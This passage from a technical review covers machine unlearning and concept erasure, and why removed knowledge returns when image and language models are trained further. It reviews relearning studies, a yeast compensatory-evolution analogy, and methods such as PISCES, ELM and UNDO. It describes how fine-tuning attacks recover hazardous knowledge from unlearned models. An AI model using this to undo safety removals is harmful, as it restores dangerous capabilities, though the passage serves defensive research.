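Freezing any 30 heads prevented most of the return on plain prompts. Freezing the stable heads, rather than random ones or the least stable, made a difference on adversarial prompts, but mainly before fine-tuning, when the rate was 10% compared with 28% and 34%. Fine-tuning then raised the rate by 6 points for stable heads, 8 for random ones and 10 for the least stable. Nobody has explained why freezing random heads helps. Adding the stable-head rule to ordinary ESD cut the return of guns from 24% to 10% on plain prompts, but only from 51% to 45% on adversarial prompts.

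Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE offers no guarantee when someone trains the model on the erased concept itself.

### Never deleted, rebuilt or taught again

An erased concept might return during further training for three reasons, each of which predicts different results. The erasure may have only suppressed the concept, and further training undid the suppression. The erasure may have deleted the concept, but the model rebuilt it from related ones, as it might produce a passable cat from what it knows about lynxes and tigers. Or the new data may have taught the model the concept again.

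| Control | If never deleted | If rebuilt from neighbours | If taught afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every example of the target out of the new data | It returns | It returns | It does not |
| Train only on distant subjects | It can return | It returns little or not at all | It does not |
| Give the same training to a model that never saw the concept | That model does not acquire it | That model acquires it too | That model acquires it if the data contain it |

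In the golf ball experiments, a classifier screened the training data, so the models could not have learned the erased concept again from that data, except from any pictures the classifier missed. Where researchers trained on the erased concept itself, as Liu and Zhang did, the models may have learned it again from the new pictures.

The celebrity results almost rule out rebuilding, because pictures of ten people contain no information about which face belongs to each of a hundred other names. When ESD's portraits went from 14% to 95% correct, the missing faces must have come from what the edited model still held. The return of guns after training on pictures of a dog is also hard to explain as rebuilding, at least from anything in those pictures. The argument against rebuilding is weaker for a broad category such as birds, which a model might approximate from other animals.

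In the harder cases, comparison with a model that never saw the concept would show whether the concept survived removal or was learned again. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They made classifiers unlearn particular training images, which reduced accuracy on those images to about 50%. Further training on only the retain set, which excluded the forgotten images, raised it to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a model trained from scratch without those images. The retained data were therefore not enough to produce the recovery, so some information about the forgotten images must have survived unlearning.

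Siddiqui and colleagues also found two predictors of which models would resist relearning. These were the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the model keeps working all along the straight line between them. This fits the first explanation, because a small change to the weights is easier to undo. But they studied classifiers that forgot individual images, and an image generator that forgets a whole concept may behave differently.

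If the first explanation is right, resurgence is more like a failed gene knockout, where the gene still produces protein, than like compensatory evolution, where mutations elsewhere make up for a gene that is really gone. The comparison is loose because the gene in a failed knockout still works from the start, while an erased concept stays hidden until the model is trained further.

This control is more complicated to use for image generators because both models would need the same text encoder. In Stable Diffusion the encoder is a separately trained network, so it would still place "cat" near "lynx" even if the generator had never seen a cat. That generator might draw something lynx-like when asked for a cat, and a lenient classifier might label it a cat. The researchers would have to subtract the rate at which this happens from the edited model's rate before attributing the rest to the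 concept having survived.

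## Return of removed knowledge when language models are trained further

When an organism loses a gene to deletion, mutations elsewhere in its DNA can make up for the loss over many generations, though the gene itself can't grow back. Geneticists call this compensatory evolution. It is the closest genetic parallel to a language model that recovers during further training, although the recovery has a different cause in each case.

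### Yeast that evolves after losing a gene

Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, took 187 yeast strains that each lacked one gene and grew at least 10% more slowly than normal yeast. They started four populations from each strain and moved a small sample of every population to fresh medium every two days for 104 days, or about 400 generations. They also evolved 22 populations of normal yeast in the same way.

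Growth improved by an average of 5% in the normal populations and 23% in the mutants, and many mutant populations came close to normal growth. Szamecz and colleagues count a strain as compensated if at least one of its four populations improved significantly and more than 95% of normal populations would. By that rule 68% of the strains compensated, but a strain can pass without regaining normal growth. The rule is also generous, because a strain that improved no more than normal yeast could have up to a 19% chance ($1 - 0.95^4$) of passing. Strains with worse defects compensated more often, but the pleiotropy of the lost gene made no difference.

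The populations recovered through different genetic changes. Szamecz and colleagues sequenced 41 of them and found an average of six point mutations in each, and 22% had also duplicated a chromosome or a large part of one. Two populations that had lost the same gene shared only 5.3% of their mutated genes, though the mutations tended to be in genes with functions related to the lost one. The only clear case of a similar gene taking over was in yeast without *RPL6B*, which had duplicated the stretch of DNA containing its near copy, *RPL6A*.

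In eight strains, deleting one gene had changed the activity of between 81 and 588 other genes. After evolution, growth had largely recovered, but typically only 10% to 30% of those genes had moved significantly back towards normal.

The new solutions also had side effects. Szamecz and colleagues grew 237 evolved populations in 14 media and compared them with their ancestors. Growth had improved in 52% of the combinations and worsened in 8%. They looked most closely at yeast without *MDM34*, a gene that helps move lipids into mitochondria. When they put the gene back into four evolved populations, the accumulated mutations were harmful in three. One of these mutations, in the gene *MGA2*, slowed the growth of normal yeast and made up for the missing gene only in media that weren't acidic.

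A mutation can also help an evolving mutant without compensating for its lost gene. *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants* describes an experiment with 20 populations of each of 37 yeast deletion strains. When the researchers put evolved mutations into normal yeast, many improved its growth too, so they were general adaptations. Others compensated for the specific defect. Less fit strains also tended to adapt faster in general, which may account for part of the 23%.

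Geneticists disagree about how often yeast compensates by disabling other genes. *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* estimates that about 20% of the protein-changing mutations in these two experiments probably disabled a gene. Szamecz and colleagues confirmed one such case: deleting *WHI2* partly restored growth in yeast without *RPB9*, but not in the presence of a drug that blocks protein synthesis. However, *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact* compared the disabled genes with Costanzo and colleagues' map of double mutants and found that losing them was usually neutral and very rarely beneficial.

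### Pruned neurons and retrained models

In an early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the models on the same task.

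The table gives F1 scores for all types of names. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
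| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs (passes through the training data), but its lowest score shows that pruning had ruined its performance on the whole task, not just on labelling places. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more harm than removing those ranked as important, so the ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most to its performance. DistilGPT2 also finished above its original score. Giving an unpruned copy the same extra training would show how much of that gain was unrelated to recovery.

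Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept instead spread about evenly across layers. The direction of the shift in DistilGPT2 is uncertain because the original model's last layer has 26% of the responsive neurons in one comparison and 7% in another.

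Some neurons took on place names while keeping older meanings. One in DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, it responded most to "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with a related meaning were primed to take over, but they caution that the relation is unclear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept a similar meaning whether or not they had picked up place names.

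| | Evolving yeast | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers removed | One gene out of about 6,000 | Half of the neurons |
| What later changes improved | Growth | Labelling of names, including places |
| Help in regaining the lost function | None from outside the cell | Thousands of labelled place names |
| Where the recovery came from | Mutations in different genes in each population | Remaining neurons, often in earlier layers |
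| Comparison group | Normal yeast evolved in parallel | Random pruning in one model |

To recover the models' performance, Lo and colleagues retrained them on data that taught the missing concept directly. Their result shows that a damaged network can relearn a task with half its neurons. It provides little evidence about whether an unlearned model will regain knowledge that its new training data don't contain.

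### Training on the removed data

Training an unlearned model on the removed data itself is the strongest test of this kind and the hardest to interpret, because any model can learn from the answers. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, ran it on their own method, BLADE, which trains a small add-on until the model is uncertain enough about the forget set. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and summarised the results as

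$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{u} + \frac{1}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-r}}$$

where $u$ is the score on material the model should keep, $p$ is the probability it gives to the removed answers, and $r$ is the overlap between its wording and theirs, measured by a score called ROUGE. Higher is better. After one pass through the forget set, the score fell by an average of 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU, a rival method.

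For example, a model with $u = 0.6$, $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$ would score 0.80. If it relearned the answers, so that $p$ and $r$ both rose to 0.8, its score would drop to 0.26, a fall of 68%. The measured falls are about what we would expect if the models could again give most of the removed answers. BLADE also started from a higher average score than PDU, so it had further to fall. Each result comes from a single run.

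Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think that BLADE moves the weights only just far enough to remove the answers. That fits its design, which stops pushing on each token once the model is uncertain enough. It also fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that image classifiers relearned less readily when unlearning had moved their weights further. But the test didn't include a model that was never trained on the answers, so it is unclear how much of the 69% is recovery and how much is ordinary learning.

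*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the removed TOFU answers and tracked the gain in ROUGE. Models treated with gradient ascent, with NPO (negative preference optimization) or by training to answer "I don't know" regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed the recovery, but models treated with it were still less resistant to relearning than a model that had never seen the data.

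Plotting gains in score can exaggerate the difference between unlearned and never-trained models. In the BLADE study, a never-trained model scores around 0.4 on ROUGE because its wrong answers share ordinary wording with the right ones. If further training raised that model from 0.40 to 0.45 and a badly damaged unlearned model from 0.05 to 0.45, the unlearned model would gain eight times as much but end at the same level. It might have recovered only its ability to write a sentence. Comparing final levels, or the accuracy of names and dates alone, would avoid this problem.

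### The same topic or the same kind of sentence

Further training on data related to the removed knowledge is a more realistic test. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested whether relearning some removed facts would bring back others, and found that few came back with the removal method it introduces. After training on two of five removed topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics at 200 steps, and 9 of 60 at 1,000 steps. Training on ten individual questions brought back 1 of 10 others. A version of NPO designed to resist relearning did much worse. After training on data without the removed facts, its worst-case accuracy on them rose to 58%.

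*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that training on text closely related to the removed subject restored more of the original answers than training on unrelated text did. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. Relearning is "benign" when the new training data don't contain the removed answers.

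They took a Llama-2 model trained on all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then trained the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the removed authors, such as their genre or awards.
- **Same form:** questions that ask for a full name in the same way, but about authors the model was meant to keep.

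To check that the second set was closer in form, they compared sentences character by character:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and $|s|$ is a text's length. "Cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set with the same topic.

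The table shows how often the models gave the exact full name.

| Steps of further training | Unlearned model, same topic (%) | Unlearned model, same form (%) | Never-trained model, either set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The control model in the last column had learned about the other 190 authors but never about these ten, and it did not learn their names from either set. The names that returned in the unlearned model must therefore have come from knowledge it still held. The test has only about ten names, so each name changes the score by about ten percentage points, but the gap between the two sets is far too large for that to matter.

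The failure of the same-topic set is surprising because its questions and answers contain the missing names. One states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, yet the model could not answer when asked for the author born there. Learning an author's birthplace evidently did not enable the model to name the author when given the birthplace.

Sets with the same form also restored more knowledge than sets with the same topic after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. SCRUB, which trains a model to produce different outputs from its original version on the forget set, suppressed the names earliest, but all of them later returned. Models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" recovered almost completely within a few steps.

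### Why the form matters

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to which words the unlearning suppressed. A typical answer in TOFU begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in", repeats the details from the question, and ends with the name. The opening recurs in many answers, while each name belongs to one author. They compared the average loss on the two kinds of token:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}}$$

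The ratio rose during unlearning, so the model lost the standard phrasing faster than the names. Further training on questions with the same form lowered the ratio. In the unlearned model, this training also moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the removed answers would have. Training on the same topic matched that direction much less closely.

A more direct test supplied the opening of the answer and let the unlearned model continue. The model gave the right name about 90% of the time at every stage of unlearning tested. Unlearning had left the names almost intact and had mainly damaged the model's ability to begin an answer of that kind. Training on other authors repaired that ability.

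This explanation fits data with rigid wording, and TOFU's wording is unusually rigid. Yoon and colleagues therefore tested a Llama-2 model on ten questions about Harry Potter, which it had learned about in its original training. Further training on passages about Harry and his friends had little effect on the scores, although the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Training on questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", strongly restored the scores. But some scores ended above those of the original model, so the new questions must also have taught the model to answer better in general. Giving the original model the same training would show the size of this general improvement.

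In a third experiment, the removed text was a biomedical review, and the new training text kept its sentences but replaced many technical terms with unrelated words. The model regained almost all of its original score on five questions about the review. Training on text that resembled the test questions restored less of the score, which suggests that recovery depends on similarity to the removed text, not to the test. But the altered text still named the enzyme the review was about, so this experiment doesn't separate form from topic as cleanly as TOFU does.

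### Training on unrelated text

In *BLUR*, even training on Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler, slightly improved answers about removed subjects. The sets of related text were larger, so models trained on them got more updates. Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between related text and filler with equal numbers of updates, and most of related text's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, filler did about as well as text about Harry himself.

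They attribute this to form as well, but their measure gives little support for that. The similarity between the *BLUR* training sets and the removed texts was always between 0.18 and 0.23, and in TOFU, a set with a similarity of 0.23 had restored nothing. They also report the best score that a model reached at any step, which favours sets with erratic results and makes differences between sets harder to see.

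Another explanation is that filler text restored the model's ability to write coherent sentences without restoring any specific knowledge. The *BLUR* comparison scores overlap with the original model's answers, and coherent answers will overlap more than incoherent ones, even if they get the facts wrong.

Yoon and colleagues also cite earlier work by Deeb and Roger, who removed knowledge of business from a model and found that training on subjects such as chemistry brought it back. Both subjects came from MMLU, where all questions have the same multiple-choice form. This shared form may have helped bring the knowledge back, even though the topics were unrelated.

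### Restored knowledge or a repaired model

In these results, "recovery" can mean that a model regains specific facts or that it regains general abilities that unlearning damaged, such as writing fluently or following a question's format. Both can happen together. In TOFU, for example, repairing the format restored access to names that unlearning had left intact.

A developer who watched only an overall score could confuse the return of removed knowledge with general repair of the model. Telling them apart requires testing retained facts as well as removed ones. If scores on both rise equally fast, general repair is likely. Side effects also need checking, because Dang and colleagues showed that unlearning can add behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, and further training might remove those without bringing back anything hazardous.

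The reference model also has to match the goal. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) removed single examples from language models and then tested the models on similar ones. In all but one case, the answers were worse than before unlearning but better than those of the model before it had learned any of the examples. The remaining knowledge would be a failure if the aim was to remove the whole subject, but it would be expected if the aim was to remove one person's record, since a model retrained without that record would still have learned from the similar ones.

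### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Fast relearning isn't evidence that models compensate better than organisms, because the number of training steps can't be compared with the number of generations. Mutations arise whether or not they help the cell, and selection then favours those that do. Gradient descent calculates how each trainable weight affects the loss and changes all of them at once in a direction that should reduce it. The evolved yeast accumulated only about six point mutations in 400 generations, while a single training step may adjust billions of weights.

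The two processes also differ in what they reward. Selection in yeast directly favoured faster growth, whereas producing the removed names did not lower the loss when Yoon and colleagues trained a model on other authors' names. The removed names came back as a side effect, which is more like pleiotropy than compensatory evolution. Retraining after pruning is closer to the yeast experiment because it rewarded the lost ability.

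The removal had left the names in the language model, just as erasure had left the celebrities in the image models, where they later returned. The yeast, in contrast, had lost its gene.

An experiment closer to the one in yeast would permanently delete part of a model, then train the model on ordinary text screened to exclude the affected knowledge. An intact copy would get the same training as a control, like the normal yeast populations. If performance returned, researchers would then test the model under new conditions, as Szamecz and colleagues did with their 14 media. Knowledge that the model could use only when questions were worded like the new training data would resemble the *MGA2* mutation, which helped in some media and not in others. The same check would be useful for the names that returned in TOFU, which researchers could ask for in several ways.

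## Ways to limit the damage and the return

Researchers usually make an edit narrower to protect other concepts and change more of the model to stop the removed concept from returning. These aims conflict, and few methods do well on both.

### Editing only what neighbours don't share

If a target concept shares only some internal directions with its neighbours, an editor can remove it along the unshared ones. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *OrthoEraser*, mainly for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They train a sparse autoencoder on one layer and pick out the features that respond most to explicit prompts. They subtract those features from the activations, run the autoencoder again, and note which other features change most. Plain removal would disturb these "coupled" features.

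Let $d$ be the total contribution of the explicit features to an activation $h$, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the coupled features' directions. The method subtracts only the part of $d$ that is perpendicular to all of them:

$$d^* = (I - QQ^T)\,d, \qquad \tilde h = h - \lambda d^*$$

If $d = (3, 4)$ and the protected direction is the horizontal axis, then $d^* = (0, 4)$. The more the target overlaps with what the editor protects, the less there is to subtract. When the angle between the two is 20 degrees, only 12% of the squared length of $d$ remains.

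A nudity detector found 646 body parts in the original model's pictures, 121 after ESD and 5 after OrthoEraser. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score barely changed (31.34 to 31.33), and the FID was only 1.15. But Shi and colleagues measured FID against the original model's pictures, and the correction is zero whenever the explicit features are inactive. Ordinary captions are therefore a weak test of damage to neighbouring concepts. Prompts such as "a man", which exposed damage in tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, would be more informative.

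The evidence for the projection step is also weaker than it looks. The reported results for plain suppression match those of SNCE, a rival method, on all three measures, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the projection.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, protect neighbours by name. Their method, NLCE, searches a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, for concepts close to the target. It drops rare and abstract ones and keeps those that look most like the target. It then multiplies the key and value matrices in cross-attention by

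$$P = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma P_N P_F$$

where $P_F$ projects onto the target's directions and $P_N$ onto the neighbours'. The first term removes the target. The second puts back whatever part of the removed material lies along the neighbours' directions.

Suppose the target and one neighbour are single directions 60 degrees apart, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. Removing the target alone would leave the neighbour with 0.75 of its length along its own direction, and the second term restores the missing 0.25. The target's vector becomes a half-strength copy of the neighbour's vector.

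NLCE next runs the network once to find where in the picture the target still receives attention. In a second run, it weakens that attention and sets the activations in those places to zero. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested flower or dog breed, relative to the original model.

| Method | Sea holly erased: target | Sea holly erased: other flowers | Bluetick hound erased: target | Bluetick hound erased: other breeds | Ten breeds erased: targets | Ten breeds erased: other breeds |
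|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.0 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| SPM | 4.0 | 69.0 | 12.0 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 58.1 |
| SLD | 0.0 | 81.6 | 8.0 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| NLCE | 0.0 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 26.8 | 91.9 |

When one breed is erased, an older method sometimes comes close to NLCE. When ten are erased, NLCE preserves the other breeds far better, but more than a quarter of the pictures of the target breeds survive. In that setting, NLCE applies a concept's edit only when it detects the concept in the prompt, so the other breeds may be preserved because their prompts trigger no edit. A prompt that only hints at an erased breed might not trigger one either.

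Removing ten concepts took 530 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 6,951 for SPM, but running the network a second time makes every picture slower to generate. OrthoEraser and NLCE, like other edits made while the model runs, offer little protection once the model's files are public.

### Precise edits in language models

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) brings ESD's negative guidance to text. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, put one of two introductions before a hazardous document. One attributes it to an expert ($c_-$) and the other to a novice ($c_+$). They then define the distribution that the edited model should have:

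$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the model gives a technical term a probability of 0.3, which rises to 0.4 after the expert introduction and falls to 0.1 after the novice one. With $\eta = 1$, the term's weight drops to $0.3 \times 0.1/0.4 = 0.075$ before rescaling. A word that is equally likely after either introduction keeps its weight. Training adjusts small matrices added to the early layers so that the model's predictions match this target, while a retain term keeps its predictions on other text stable.

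On Zephyr-7B, ELM cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, and MMLU fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. RMU did about as well (30.5% and 57.5%), but ELM's replies on the removed subject were more fluent. Their perplexity, measured by a separate language model, was 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the original model. Without the retain term, ELM's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM also harms closely related subjects and that its replies are sometimes fluent but make little sense.

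ELM decides what the model should output and lets training find the weights. PISCES, the method that Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduce, looks for the concept in the weights themselves. PISCES edits the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream, in four steps:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to express each neuron's vector as a sum of features.
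2. Find the features that make words about the concept more or less likely, and check them by hand.
3. Select the neurons in which such a feature is strong, relative to its highest value in any neuron.
4. Set the feature to a negative value in those neurons, rebuild their vectors and write them back into the model.

If the feature for golf peaks at 2.0 and the threshold is 30% of that peak, the method edits every neuron in which the feature reaches 0.6. An edit strength of 1 sets the feature to $-2.0$ in each of those neurons. The change is permanent and adds no separate component that could be detached.

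Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from two models. They then trained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after filtering out passages that answered the test questions. All figures are percentages of the original model's score. MEMIT is an older method that overwrites individual facts.

| Model and method | Target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after further training |
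|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

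The most useful comparison is between PISCES and RMU on Llama. The two methods performed almost equally before further training, but much less of the removed knowledge returned after PISCES. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but it had ruined the model, so its resistance may only reflect general damage.

Even after PISCES, further training brought accuracy back to more than half of its original level. It is unclear how much of this recovery was ordinary learning, because there was no comparison with a model that had never been trained on the concept.

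The edit takes about a fifth of the computation that ELM needs to remove one concept from Gemma, and further concepts add almost none. This excludes the computation used to train the autoencoders, which already existed for both models. The method also depends on the features the autoencoders have learned. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. Removing concepts with more selected features tended to reduce the models' general ability more, probably because small errors in the rebuilt vectors add up.

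### Choosing where to edit

PISCES searches all the MLP layers for a concept. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that it matters which stage of processing is edited. When a language model names an athlete's sport, certain MLP layers first look up facts about the athlete and add them to the residual stream. Later parts of the model extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing, a common way of choosing what to edit, ranks parts by their effect on the answer, so it tends to pick the extraction stage. Editing that stage blocks one way of retrieving the fact but leaves the fact in place.

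To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

When Guo and colleagues edited the layers that look up facts, the false answers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than with any other choice of layers. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the removed facts came back after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits to layers chosen by causal tracing.

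There were only three sports, so a model that had lost the facts would score about 33% by chance. If the reported figures are plain accuracies, a score of 20% shows that the false answers persisted, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the true ones. The classifiers give better evidence of loss. They could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, and did so least often after lookup edits.

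Lookup edits also had slightly smaller side effects. On a second set of general facts, they less often affected similar facts that the researchers wanted to keep.

The advantage does not hold for every task. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of layers did about equally well. The relearning comparison was informative only for the task with selected athletes, because in the other tasks the facts returned too easily or hardly at all. Finding the lookup layers also takes manual analysis for each kind of fact.

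Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't help to edit it. Guo and colleagues agree only about output-based methods, which often did no better than training the whole model. This may be partly because backups like those in GPT-2 small can hide a part's effect on the answer.

Limiting an edit to part of a model can help even when that part is chosen at random. In the tests of SHACE, for example, freezing random attention heads helped. Guo and colleagues, however, used randomly chosen MLPs as a control, and editing the lookup layers worked better.

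### Moving the weights further

Siddiqui and colleagues built three methods on their finding that image classifiers relearn less readily when unlearning has moved their weights further:

- **Distance regularisation** trains on the retain set and rewards distance from the original weights. Wybitul and colleagues used the same idea in a language model.
- **Weight distortion** adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training on the retain set.
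- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** raises the loss halfway between the original and the new weights, so that no easy straight path leads back.

The first two resisted relearning much better than existing methods. The third created a barrier but moved the weights only a short way, and it worked less well, so distance seems to matter more than the barrier. Distance regularisation also helped when applied after other unlearning methods. TAR, a method designed to resist retraining by simulating it, added no protection in the same test.

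The most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. This is to be expected, because training on the retain set has to restore whatever the movement destroyed, and it can't restore what the set doesn't cover. The experiments used small classifiers and unusual pictures of each class, since even a model that has never seen a typical picture usually labels it correctly.

Moving a model's weights far from their original values doesn't prove that the information was deleted. The classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, so doubling the weights before that step moves them a long way without changing the output. Doubling can also slow relearning, because an update of the same size changes a larger weight by a smaller fraction. Researchers could check for this by scaling the weights back to their original size before retraining. The concern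 applies mainly to distance regularisation, since noise disrupts the pattern of the weights as well as their size.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a gradual version of the noise method that repeatedly mixes the current weights with random ones during unlearning. If each round kept 90% of the current weights, the original weights' share would fall to about 10% after 22 rounds, not counting whatever training restored between rounds.

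### Copying the behaviour into a new network

The most drastic way to discard the old weights is to distil the unlearned model into a new network. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first showed why training the old network to imitate another model isn't enough.

They trained one language model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an "oracle" on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages by minimising

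$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the oracle's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the copy's. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly, and training brought it close to zero. The copy now behaved like a model that had never seen Korean. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained both on Korean text, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle. A new network with random weights that had copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself.

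A second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, gave the same result. Both experiments show that matching outputs do not prove deletion, even when the match is nearly perfect.

A developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The new network is still trained on Korean sentences, but it learns to match the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the actual next words. They tried three unlearning methods for the teacher: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. This agrees with Kodama and colleagues' findings in small logic networks.

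The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. Distillation helps keep a removed concept from returning, but it does not reduce side effects, because any damage to neighbouring concepts in the teacher should pass to the student. An edit as selective as PISCES might make a better teacher than the three that Lee and colleagues tried.

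Training a new network from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of fresh random weights. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one, so the damage is mostly shrinkage. Shrinkage alone leaves the pattern of the weights intact, and the repair must therefore do much of the removal, by building the wanted abilities over what is left.

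At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took. It needed labels for 0.01% of the training data. It also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

A later forum discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives a less favourable result, about half the robustness of data filtering for 30% of the computation, and acknowledges that this is still a lot of computation. The test was severe. The attacker could train for 500 steps, on 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, and keep the best of nine learning rates. Even the arithmetic oracle reached 50%. No removal method can stop a model from learning a subject again, so the most a developer can ask is that relearning it take as much training as learning it for the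 first time.

Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so applying unlearning to the large model first would add little cost.

### Never learning the concept

Lee and colleagues' oracles show the appeal of filtering the training data, since they had no dormant knowledge of Korean or multiplication that later training could restore. But the researchers knew exactly which texts to leave out. In a real collection, someone has to label everything before training starts, and the filter will miss some unwanted material, as the nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0's pictures suggests. Filtering may also weaken the model's knowledge of related subjects, since a model trained without virology texts has less to draw on when it answers questions about vaccines.

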